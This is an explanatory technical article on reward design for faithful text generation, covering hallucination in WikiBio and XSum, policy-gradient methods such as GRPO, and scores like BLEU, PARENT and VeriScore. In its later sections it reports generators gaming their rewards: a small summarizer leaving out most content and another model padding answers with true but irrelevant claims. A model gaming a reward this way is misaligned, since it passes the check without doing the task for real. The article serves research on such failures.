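# Word-level and instance-level rewards for faithful text generation

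## Faithfulness errors and how a text generator is trained on rewards

Many text generators work from a source. Some turn a table of sports results into a report, and others answer questions from a few retrieved documents. The output is faithful when the source supports everything in it. Generators often make faithfulness errors, which tend to be in small details. A paragraph may read well and be mostly right, but contain a wrong date or a nationality that isn't in the source.

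Reinforcement learning is one way to correct faithfulness errors. The generator produces texts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the texts with higher rewards more likely. Most systems assign a single reward to the whole text. Fewer reward or penalize individual words, which is where the errors occur.

### Four unsupported words

The problem is easiest to see in table-to-text generation, where a model describes a table in sentences, because the source is small enough for a reader to check every word against it. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies from *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016). Each entry pairs an infobox, the box of facts beside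 an article, with the article's first sentence.

The example infobox describes Kian Emadi, a track cyclist. Its eight rows give his name, full name (Kian Emadi-Coffin), discipline (track), role (rider), rider type (sprinter), professional years ("2012-present"), professional team (Sky Track Cycling) and current team ("retired"). The first sentence of the article is the reference, the human-written text that a model should learn to produce: "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist".

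The table supports the name and the sport. No row contains "cyclist", but a reader can infer it from the team's name. No row mentions the birth date or the nationality, so four of the sentence's eight content words ("29", "july", "1992" and "british") are unsupported. A strict reader might also question "is", since one row contains "retired" and another contains "present".

Both unsupported facts are true, since Emadi was born on that date and is British. But faithfulness is about whether a text matches its source, so a true statement can still be unfaithful. For *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) hired crowd workers to compare descriptions of WikiBio tables. The workers had to count any information missing from the table against a sentence, even if it was true or valuable. This rule makes sense because a system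 given only the table can't get Emadi's date of birth from it. If the system outputs the right date, it has either memorized it or produced it by chance.

A faithful statement can also be false. Lebret and colleagues found that the infobox and first sentence of the article on the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes gave different birth months. A model that copied the month from the infobox would be faithful even if that month were wrong.

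The same workers also judged whether a sentence sounded natural and whether it captured the most important information in the table. Researchers usually measure this last quality, informativeness, alongside faithfulness because an empty text would count as faithful.

A hallucination is content in a generated text that the source does not support, and a divergence is such content in a human-written reference. Emadi's birth date and nationality are divergences. The Wikipedia editor who wrote them made no error, because nobody had asked for a summary of the infobox. If a model learns from such pairs and then gives another cyclist a nationality that the table lacks, it hallucinates. In *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) also use "divergence" for references that leave out facts from the table, but an omission does not make a text unfaithful.

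### Why ordinary training copies the errors

Reference texts in WikiBio usually diverge from their tables by including information that the tables don't support. The dataset contains 728,321 articles, and Lebret and colleagues report that a first sentence has 26.1 tokens on average, of which only 9.5 also occur in the table. (A token is the unit that a model generates, a word or part of a word.) Function words and paraphrases account for much of that gap, so the gap alone is weak evidence of divergence. Dhingra and colleagues therefore had three workers judge whether each reference mentioned only what a reader could infer from its table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra.

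The 62% is a rough measure. Agreement among the workers was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance), and they sometimes differed over what one can reasonably infer. It also counts whole references, so a sentence with one unsupported word counts the same as one that is mostly invented. Still, another result from the same study also suggests that the references are not ideal answers. In side-by-side comparisons, the workers preferred the best neural model's output to the human-written references.

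The standard way to train a generator takes them as ideal all the same. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters until the references become as probable as possible. For a table $T$ and a reference with words $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_L$, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, T).$$

Each word of the reference contributes one term to the loss. At the position of "british", the loss falls when the model puts more probability on "british", whether or not the table has a row for nationality. Suppose that among training tables like Emadi's, with no such row, 40% of the references continue with "british". The loss is then lowest when the model gives the word a probability of 0.4, so a model that minimizes the loss will state nationalities that are not in the table. The nationalities in the training data were mostly true, but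 for a new table the model is guessing, so learning from these true divergences can lead it to hallucinate false nationalities.

One version of the model that Lebret and colleagues trained made such a guess about Parker-Rhodes, whose infobox does not directly give his occupation. It called him an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton. Lebret and colleagues explain that the model fell back on the most common occupation for a dead person on Wikipedia. A version with fuller access to the table correctly called him a computer scientist. They also note that their loss penalized a wrong nationality no more than a wrong determiner, such as "a" in place of "the".

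Discarding the divergent references would remove the bad examples, but it would also remove most of the data in WikiBio, including the supported half of the sentence about Emadi.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the generator on a score for the text it writes, rather than on the reference text, and the score can take the table into account. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), an early application to text, treats the generator as an agent, the choice of each next word as an action, and the probabilities used to make that choice as the agent's policy. The agent receives a reward only when the text is complete. The paper used BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference, as one of its rewards. Later work on tables used PARENT, which also compares the text with the table.

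Ranzato and colleagues also made the change to address a problem they call exposure bias. Under maximum likelihood training, a model only ever continues correct text, because each term of the loss is conditioned on the true preceding words. When it generates text, it continues its own output, including any mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. Training the model on its own samples exposes it to such mistakes.

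The goal is a high expected reward, meaning the average of the reward $r(y)$ over the texts $y$ that the model would produce for a source $x$. Changing the parameters $\theta$ affects this average only through the probabilities of the texts. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

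The right-hand side is again an average over the model's own texts, so a sample can estimate it. The reward itself needs no derivative. It can be a count of matching phrases or the verdict of another model. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, the simplest policy gradient method. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and so one sampled text gives the estimate

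$$\big(r(y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $T$ is now the length of the text, $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected. The difference $r(y) - b$ is the advantage. When it is positive, the update raises the probability of every word in the sample, each in its own context. When it is negative, the update lowers them all.

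Why subtract a baseline at all? Take two sampled texts with rewards of 0.7 and 0.8. Without a baseline the update pushes both up, the second slightly harder, and the difference between them emerges only over many samples. With a baseline of 0.75 the better text goes up and the worse one goes down. The subtraction introduces no bias, as Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show in a short derivation. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled text, its average contribution is

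$$b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all texts always add up to one. A good baseline leaves the expected gradient alone and makes individual estimates less noisy.

Rennie and colleagues proposed a baseline that needs no extra model. For each input, the generator also produces a greedy text by choosing the most probable word at every step, and the reward of that text becomes $b$. A sample has a positive advantage only if its reward is higher than that of the text the model would currently output in use. They called the method self-critical and applied it to image captions. In 2020, Rebuffel and colleagues applied it to table-to-text generation, where it also helps correct for differences between tables. Tables with faithful references yield high rewards almost regardless of the sample, while those with divergent references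 yield low ones. The greedy text is generated from the same table as the sample, so subtracting its reward cancels much of that difference.

A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word texts, so a random policy would almost never find a good one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started reinforcement learning from a model already trained with maximum likelihood, and this is still the usual practice. The rewards then have to undo any unwanted patterns the model learned from divergent references.

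### PPO and GRPO

Two later methods are common in work on large language models. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes the ratio of each word's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that moving the probability further in a single update does not improve the training objective. PPO usually also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward, and uses that estimate to compute each token's advantage.

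The value model is typically as large as the generator, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ texts for the same prompt, scores each one, and measures each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

It then performs a clipped update, as PPO does. Suppose the group has eight texts, and the reward is 1 for a text without hallucinations and 0 for any other. If two texts get a 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two faithful texts each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get about −0.58 each. If all eight texts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

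*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for prompts on which nearly all samples succeed or nearly all fail. If the group has seven faithful texts and one hallucinated text, the hallucinated text receives an advantage of about −2.65. This is more than four times the penalty that each of the six failures received before, though the text may be no worse than they were.

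In its common form, GRPO gives every token of a text the same $A_i$. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the method therefore has no explicit way to distinguish good steps from bad ones in long reasoning. Deciding which parts of a text caused its reward is called the credit assignment problem.

### One number or many

All of these updates fit one pattern. Leaving aside clipping and division by length, each sampled text contributes

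$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

and the methods differ in where the factors $A_t$ come from. An instance-level reward is a function that takes a source and a whole text and returns one number; papers also call it a sequence-level or response-level reward. In REINFORCE and in common GRPO it makes $A_t$ the same for every word. A word-level reward returns a value for each position, and those values can differ within one text, so that "british" can receive a negative factor while "track" receives a positive one.

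Several units lie between the word and the whole text. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences, treats each sentence as a step, and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence has no bearing on it, and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. Rebuffel and colleagues (2021) use statements, which are spans of text that each express a single idea. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses claims, defined as the shortest spans that make a factual assertion one can check on its own. Statements and claims are nearly the same, and a long sentence may contain several. The units compare as follows when applied to the sentence about Emadi.

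| Unit of reward | Words that share one value | Effect on the Emadi sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | All words of the text | One number for everything |
| Sentence or step | All words of one sentence | The same, since the text has only one sentence |
| Claim or statement | The words that express one fact | Separate values for birth date, nationality and sport |
| Word | None need share | "1992" can receive a different value from "july" |

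The last two rows differ when a claim is partly right. If the table gave Emadi's date of birth as 29 July 1993, the claim about his birth would be wrong as a whole, but only "1992" would need to change.

A system can check text in units of one size and reward it in units of another. For example, it may verify every claim in an answer and then use the share of correct claims as a single reward. This reward is instance-level even though the checking is fine-grained, because every word in the answer receives the same factor.

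Conversely, a method can derive different factors for different words from a score for whole texts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that in GRPO with process supervision, each step earns a reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that follow. Rewards per step thus become values per token, though these values reflect a token's position as well as its content. Rennie and colleagues tried something similar using only a score for the finished caption. To get the baseline for the word at position $t$, they kept the sampled words before it, let the model complete the caption greedily from there, and scored the result, which gave each word its own advantage. This brought no significant further gain on their captioning task, and they continued with the plain version. The experiment is not evidence against word-level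 rewards as such, because it added no information about which words were wrong.

### How small the errors are

The case for rewarding smaller units of text depends on how errors are distributed within an answer. If most words in a bad answer were wrong, giving every word the same reward would do little harm. Li and colleagues measured this distribution in a pilot study of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters. They used FinLLM-Eval, a benchmark of financial questions whose answers must be based on numerical evidence in the documents provided.

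On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. In a 400-token answer, that is about eleven tokens at the mean and seven or eight at the median, perhaps a couple of wrong figures and a date. Yet when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one response with a hallucination. Groups with hallucinations in at least five responses accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

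The high figure for groups is not very surprising, since only 34.6% of the untrained model's answers on the test set were free of hallucinations. At that rate, all eight answers in a group would rarely be clean. The figure for tokens is low partly because the method in *BALTO* marks only the smallest span responsible for an error. In a false claim about revenue, for example, only the percentage counts as hallucinated, and marking the whole claim would give a larger share.

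The labels come from a language model too. When annotators checked that model on 90 samples from three benchmarks, 81.3% of the hallucinations it flagged were real, and it caught 92.4% of the real ones. False alarms at that rate would inflate both figures somewhat, but they could hardly change the conclusion that hallucinations make up a small share of the tokens. The share may be larger in other kinds of text. The reference for Kian Emadi is a single short sentence, and half of its content words lack support.

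## BLEU, PARENT and other scores used as one reward for a whole text

A reward can make a generator more faithful only if it is higher for faithful texts than for unfaithful ones. Many systems have used evaluation scores as rewards, but researchers designed those scores to compare finished systems over a whole test set. Some of the scores don't use the source, and others combine it with a human-written reference, which may itself contain words the source doesn't support.

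### BLEU and a wrong birth year

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in a generated text also occur in the reference. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. If $\#_G(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the generated text $G$, and $\#_R(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference $R$, then the precision for length $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\#_G(g), \#_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \#_G(g)}.$$

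The minimum prevents a text from earning extra credit by repeating a matching word. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths one to four and multiplies it by a penalty for short texts, since a text of a few safe words could otherwise reach perfect precision:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - |R|/|G|}\big)\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The reference for the cyclist Kian Emadi has 14 tokens, counting the brackets and the full stop. If a model reproduces it but writes "1993" for "1992", one word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four no longer match, so the precisions are 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11. Their product is 0.375, and BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.78. If the model instead keeps the right year and writes "b." for "born", just as many sequences fail to match, so BLEU gives this harmless abbreviation the same score as the false date.

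How much a wrong word lowers BLEU depends on its position. A wrong first name changes only one word sequence of each length because nothing comes before it, so BLEU is still 0.92. When "runner" replaces "cyclist" near the end of the sentence, BLEU is 0.86.

BLEU doesn't use the table, so a copy of the reference gets a perfect score even though the table doesn't support half of its content words. The sentence "kian emadi is a track cyclist", which keeps only the supported parts, gets a BLEU of zero. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its four-word precision is zero, and BLEU multiplies the precisions together.

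That last problem hardly matters when researchers compute BLEU over thousands of sentences at once, as they usually do, but a reward needs a value for each text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) replaced BLEU with a related score, GLEU, because BLEU has drawbacks as a reward for single sentences. Ranzato and colleagues also trained on ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's pairs of adjacent words appear in the text. Like BLEU and GLEU, ROUGE-2 compares the text only with the reference.

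Dhingra and colleagues give an example in which BLEU ranks a false sentence above a correct one. The table describes Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle, and the reference calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table doesn't mention. One generated text says he was a drummer in "the California band Grateful Dead", which is false. Another calls him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which is correct and in the table. BLEU is 0.79 for the false sentence and 0.73 for the correct one, because "band" and the words around it match the reference.

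### PARENT, which also uses the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for references like this one. It first estimates the probability $w(g)$ that an n-gram $g$ is correct given the table. In the simpler version, $w(g)$ is the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table, including the row names. In the Emadi example, $w(g)$ is 1 for "track", 0 for "british" and 0.5 for "british track". A second version uses the training data to estimate how often a word accompanies each word in the table, so "cyclist" might get a value above 0 if the table contains "cycling".

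PARENT's precision, called entailed precision, is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g} \#_G(g)\,\big[P(g \in R) + \big(1 - P(g \in R)\big)\, w(g)\big]}{\sum_{g} \#_G(g)}, \qquad P(g \in R) = \frac{\min(\#_G(g), \#_R(g))}{\#_G(g)}.$$

An n-gram in the reference gets full credit. Any other n-gram $g$ gets credit $w(g)$, so correct information from the table earns credit even if the reference omits it.

Recall runs in the other direction and measures how much of the reference the text recovers. Here PARENT weights each n-gram of the reference by its support in the table:

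$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\#_G(g), \#_R(g)\big)\, w(g)}{\sum_{g} \#_R(g)\, w(g)}.$$

A text can leave out "july 1992" without penalty because neither word is in the table. As in BLEU, both quantities are geometric means over n-gram lengths one to four.

The third component, table coverage $E_r(T)$, is the share of a value's words that appear in the text in the right order, averaged over all rows. The Emadi reference covers all of the name and discipline, half of the full name and a third of the professional team, for an average of 0.35 over the eight rows. PARENT combines the two kinds of recall as $E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda} E_r(T)^{\lambda}$, and the final score is the harmonic mean of $E_p$ and $E_r$.

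This ranks the three sentences for the Dahlquist table correctly. The sentence that mentions the Grateful Dead scores 0.76, a plain "was a drummer" scores 0.82, and the sentence that mentions Seattle, Washington scores 0.84.

### Full credit for "british"

However, entailed precision does not penalize a hallucination that matches a divergent reference. If a model writes "british" and the reference contains "british", then $P(g \in R) = 1$ and the word gets full credit, whatever the table contains.

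The Emadi example shows how much this matters. The scores below follow from the formulas, with the simpler version of $w(g)$. The last column leaves out table coverage, which is the same for all six texts.

| Generated text | Unsupported content words | BLEU | Entailed precision | PARENT without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "1993" for "1992" | 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
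| "b." for "born" | 4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "french" for "british" | 4 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| "british" left out | 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "kian emadi is a track cyclist." | 0 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

Leaving out the unsupported "british" lowers the entailed precision from 1 to 0.90, because the new sequences "a track" and "is a track" are not in the reference and get only partial credit. It also lowers recall, since "british track" counts as half supported. The only fully faithful sentence comes last in both PARENT columns. Its score of 0.06 is extreme because the sentence shares no run of four words with the reference, and PARENT replaces the resulting zero with a tiny constant ($10^{-5}$). A text can leave out Dahlquist's unsupported band and still match a long run of words, because the band comes at the end of the reference, whereas Emadi's unsupported words are in the middle.

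These numbers also make guessing worthwhile. Suppose the reference is certain to name a nationality. Leaving it out scores 0.80, a wrong guess 0.77 and a right guess 1.00. Guessing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds about 13%.

PARENT gives full credit to n-grams that match the reference. Dhingra and colleagues explained this choice in a footnote, where they considered it unlikely that a system would produce the same extra n-gram as the reference and gave "Silkworm" as an example. This assumption is reasonable for the name of an obscure band but much less so for a nationality, because a few dozen nationalities cover most biographies. It is also weaker in training than in evaluation, because the references used to compute the reward are usually the ones the model has already learned from.

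One remedy is to drop the reference. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines PARENT-T, which computes precision from $w(g)$ alone and recall from table coverage alone. Under this precision, the Emadi reference gets 0.17 and the short faithful sentence gets 0.40, so the faithful sentence now correctly ranks higher. The words "british" and "french" count equally as unsupported, but so do "is", "a", "born" and "cyclist". A list of words from the table would get a precision of 1, so something else has to keep the text fluent.

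Wang and colleagues used PARENT-T only for evaluation. An earlier table-to-text system had a higher PARENT precision than theirs (63.9 against 62.9) but a lower PARENT-T precision (41.1 against 43.5). Human raters agreed with PARENT-T, giving the earlier system a lower precision (76.3 against 79.8). This is only one pair of systems, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

### Agreement with human judgement

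PARENT became attractive as a reward because it agreed closely with human judgments. Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 comparisons of two texts for the same table from about 500 workers. They turned these into one human score per system and correlated those with the automatic scores, first across four systems of different kinds and then across thirteen settings of a single neural model. The average of the two correlations was 0.478 for BLEU and 0.913 for PARENT. ROUGE did worst, with a correlation of −0.585 among the thirteen settings, so tuning that model by ROUGE would have tended to select worse versions.

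The 0.913 correlation is for a version whose $\lambda$ was tuned on the same human judgements. With $\lambda$ set by a rule of thumb, the correlation was 0.838, still far higher than BLEU's. Without table coverage, the correlation dropped to 0.328.

These figures also describe whole systems, each averaged over 1,100 tables, while a reward must distinguish between two texts for the same table. For such pairs, PARENT agreed with the workers about 60% of the time and BLEU 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair and the differences were often subtle, so even an ideal score would have fallen well short of 100%.

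How bad 60% is for a reward depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Reinforcement learning averages over a very large number of samples, so random errors in the score mostly cancel out and slow training more than they bias it. More samples don't remove systematic errors. If PARENT gives credit for "british" whenever the reference contains it, further training only reinforces the model's habit of writing the word.

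### Rewarding BLEU and rare table entries

Before PARENT existed, researchers who wanted a table-to-text reward that used the table had to build one. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Comprehensive Description Generation from Factual Attribute-value Tables*, added a measure called information richness to BLEU. For a table with words $x_1, \dots, x_m$, it is

$$\text{Rich}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i} f_i\, u_i\, \mathbb{1}[x_i \in y]}{\sum_{i} f_i\, u_i},$$

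where $f_i$ is larger when the word's row is rare in the training set, and $u_i$ is a TF-IDF weight, which is larger for rare words. A word also counts as mentioned if the text contains one of its synonyms. The reward for WikiBio was $0.4\,\text{Rich} + 0.6\,\text{BLEU}$. A biography thus earns more by mentioning where a scholar studied than by repeating the name.

Richness measures only coverage, so it stays the same if a model inserts "french" into an otherwise unchanged sentence. Only the BLEU part can penalize an unsupported word, and only when the reference lacks that word.

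Even so, the texts seem to have become more accurate. With the reward alone, richness on WikiBio rose from 28.2 to 35.8 and BLEU from 43.5 to 45.2. For the human evaluation, Liu and colleagues combined the reward with an attention mechanism that steers the model towards rows it has neglected. Workers who ranked three systems by correctness gave this one an average rank of 1.61, against 1.95 for the basic model and 1.71 for a stronger earlier one (lower is better). Perhaps sentences full of table content leave less room for unsupported claims, or perhaps the attention mechanism accounts for most of the improvement; the ranking can't distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues still found some errors, such as "in the national football league" in biographies whose tables mention no league.

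### PARENTing

In 2020, Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT as the reward in a method they called PARENTing. Their results are the strongest early evidence that a single score for a whole text can improve table-to-text generation.

The training is self-critical, with the PARENT score of the greedy text as the baseline. Rebuffel and colleagues combined this with ordinary maximum likelihood training on the references:

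$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}.$$

The results depended heavily on the weight $\gamma$. The researchers first tried 0.9987, a value from *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). PARENT scores rose strongly, but fluency collapsed, and BLEU fell to less than half of what earlier models had reached. A model can evidently raise its PARENT score considerably while producing disfluent text. They settled on 0.9, which gives the likelihood term about 77 times as much weight as before. The drawback is that the likelihood term, which protects fluency, also trains the model to produce the unsupported words in the references.

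They also left table coverage out of the training reward but kept it in the evaluation. A good biography uses only some of the facts in its infobox, while a reward for coverage pushes the model to include all of them. Coverage is also slow to compute. The resulting reward is in the last column of the Emadi table, and is the version of PARENT whose correlation with human judgement was only 0.328.

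Rebuffel and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time, and on a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The second dataset, WebNLG, consists of small sets of facts and descriptions that people wrote specifically for them, so its references diverge from the facts much less than those in WikiBio. The scores before and after the additional training were as follows.

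| Model and dataset | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, WikiBio | 42.80 → 44.17 | 78.70 → 80.01 | 45.16 → 46.60 | 55.10 → 56.72 |
| Transformer, WikiBio | 41.09 → 42.40 | 80.02 → 80.37 | 44.31 → 45.83 | 54.74 → 56.15 |
| LSTM, WebNLG | 54.9 → 63.20 | 73.15 → 74.51 | 69.91 → 70.68 | 69.67 → 71.27 |
| Transformer, WebNLG | 53.45 → 57.07 | 75.17 → 75.06 | 64.15 → 66.70 | 67.38 → 69.01 |

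Nearly all the scores rose. Since PARENT was the reward, higher PARENT scores mainly show that the optimization worked. The BLEU gains, which exceeded eight points for the LSTM on WebNLG, are more informative because BLEU was not part of the reward. But the two scores are related, since both count n-grams shared with the reference.

Precision is the score that relates to hallucination, and its gains are the least certain. Only the LSTM's precision gain on WikiBio was statistically significant, and the Transformer's precision on WebNLG fell slightly. Recall improved by a statistically significant amount in all four cases. These results suggest that PARENTing reduced omissions more than it reduced unsupported content.

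A model can easily raise its precision by writing less, so Rebuffel and colleagues checked for this on WikiBio. After PARENTing, the average length of the LSTM's texts rose from 19.17 to 19.78 words, so the model had not gained precision by shortening them. The original model was less precise in texts of more than about 30 words (77.8) than in shorter ones (78.8), while the trained model's precision was 80.0 for both. The trained model also copied slightly more words from the table, 9.9 instead of 9.3 in the shorter texts.

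Human annotators then rated texts for 100 WikiBio tables. Each table came with the reference, a text from the PARENTing LSTM and a text from Liu and colleagues' system.

| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table rows mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 91.7% | 32.1% | 4.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | 84.5% | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| PARENTing LSTM | 94% | 72.6% | 4.22 |

The 14-point lead over the system of Liu and colleagues is large and comes without a loss of fluency. It is also consistent with the formulas, since PARENT can penalize an unsupported word through the table as well as through the reference. But the annotators didn't rate the LSTM as it was before PARENTing. That model already had a PARENT precision of 78.7, compared with 76.1 for the system of Liu and colleagues, so part of the lead may come from the underlying model. The ratings therefore don't show how much the reward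 itself improved factual accuracy.

Rebuffel and colleagues describe another limit of PARENT. In a table covering several basketball players, "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high score if any player had scored 20, because the table supports every word in the sentence. They also argued in 2021 that BLEU and PARENT rewards lose signal because divergences occur at the word level.

### Entailment as a reward for summaries

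A reward can avoid the problem of divergent references by checking the text only against its source. PARENT-T does this for tables by matching words. Word matching is too crude for news articles, so researchers turned to entailment models, classifiers that estimate whether one text follows from another.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers on such a reward. Their main dataset, XSum, contains about 200,000 BBC articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the reference summary of the rest, and so it often contains information that the rest doesn't repeat, much as a biography's first sentence goes beyond its infobox. Summed over a summary $y$ of an article $x$, the reward is

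$$(1 - \alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;+\; \alpha\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the summarizer before reinforcement learning and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. The logarithm makes the classifier's verdict very uneven. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.95 loses only 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.05 loses 3. The second term holds the model close to its starting point. It can be split into a value for each word, but those values contain no information about faithfulness. The entailment score arrives only at the last token, as one number for the whole summary.

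With an 11-billion-parameter model and $\alpha = 0.1$, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters assessed summaries of 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. They found 56.6% of the trained model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% of the original model's and 23.6% of the references. They also judged the trained model's summaries better at capturing what was important (78.0% against 61.6%) and more concise (61.0% against 35.0%).

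Roit and colleagues also used the same classifier as a filter, removing every training pair it rejected and training on the remaining 60% with maximum likelihood. Raters found only 31.3% of the resulting summaries fully supported. The classifier therefore worked much better as a reward than as a filter, which is good evidence for reinforcement learning even with one score per text.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". The average summary length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. Such changes are often desirable, but they can go too far. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the references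 and earned its reward by leaving out most of the content.

The gap between the classifier's 94.7% and the raters' 56.6% matters most when choosing a reward. Part of the gap comes from the strict instructions, and the rest from errors the classifier missed. By majority vote, 39 of the trained model's 100 summaries had unsupported content, and in 28 of these the problem was local, mostly an added name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was roughly right but not mentioned in the article. The classifier accepted most of these summaries, possibly because it had picked up the same background knowledge in training. Roit and colleagues note that training can't remove errors the reward doesn't detect. They add that their classifier doesn't show which part of a summary is wrong, whereas slower methods based on questions and answers could locate the unsupported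 words.

### Checking long answers against the web

Large language models often answer questions at length from memory, with no source document in the prompt. A scorer can still search for evidence afterwards and check the answer against it. This measures factuality rather than faithfulness in the strict sense, because the generator never saw the evidence, but the reward takes the same form.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built their reward on VeriScore, a method that extracts the checkable claims from an answer, searches the web for each one and asks a language model whether the results support it. The original program needed about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and brought the time below five seconds. If an answer contains $F$ supported and $U$ unsupported claims, its reward is

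$$r(y) = \frac{F}{F + U + 1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is better than } y_0].$$

The first term is the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above $y_0$, a reference model's answer to the same question. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

They first used supervised training to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, then applied GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. The number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0, so shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons.

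Those results come from a run with $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, which left out the term for detail.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
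| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for share and detail gave the best results on factual measures, but the judge liked the resulting answers least. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled them with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model about the lawyer Leon Wildes. The model described him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore cannot penalize such an answer because every claim in it is true.

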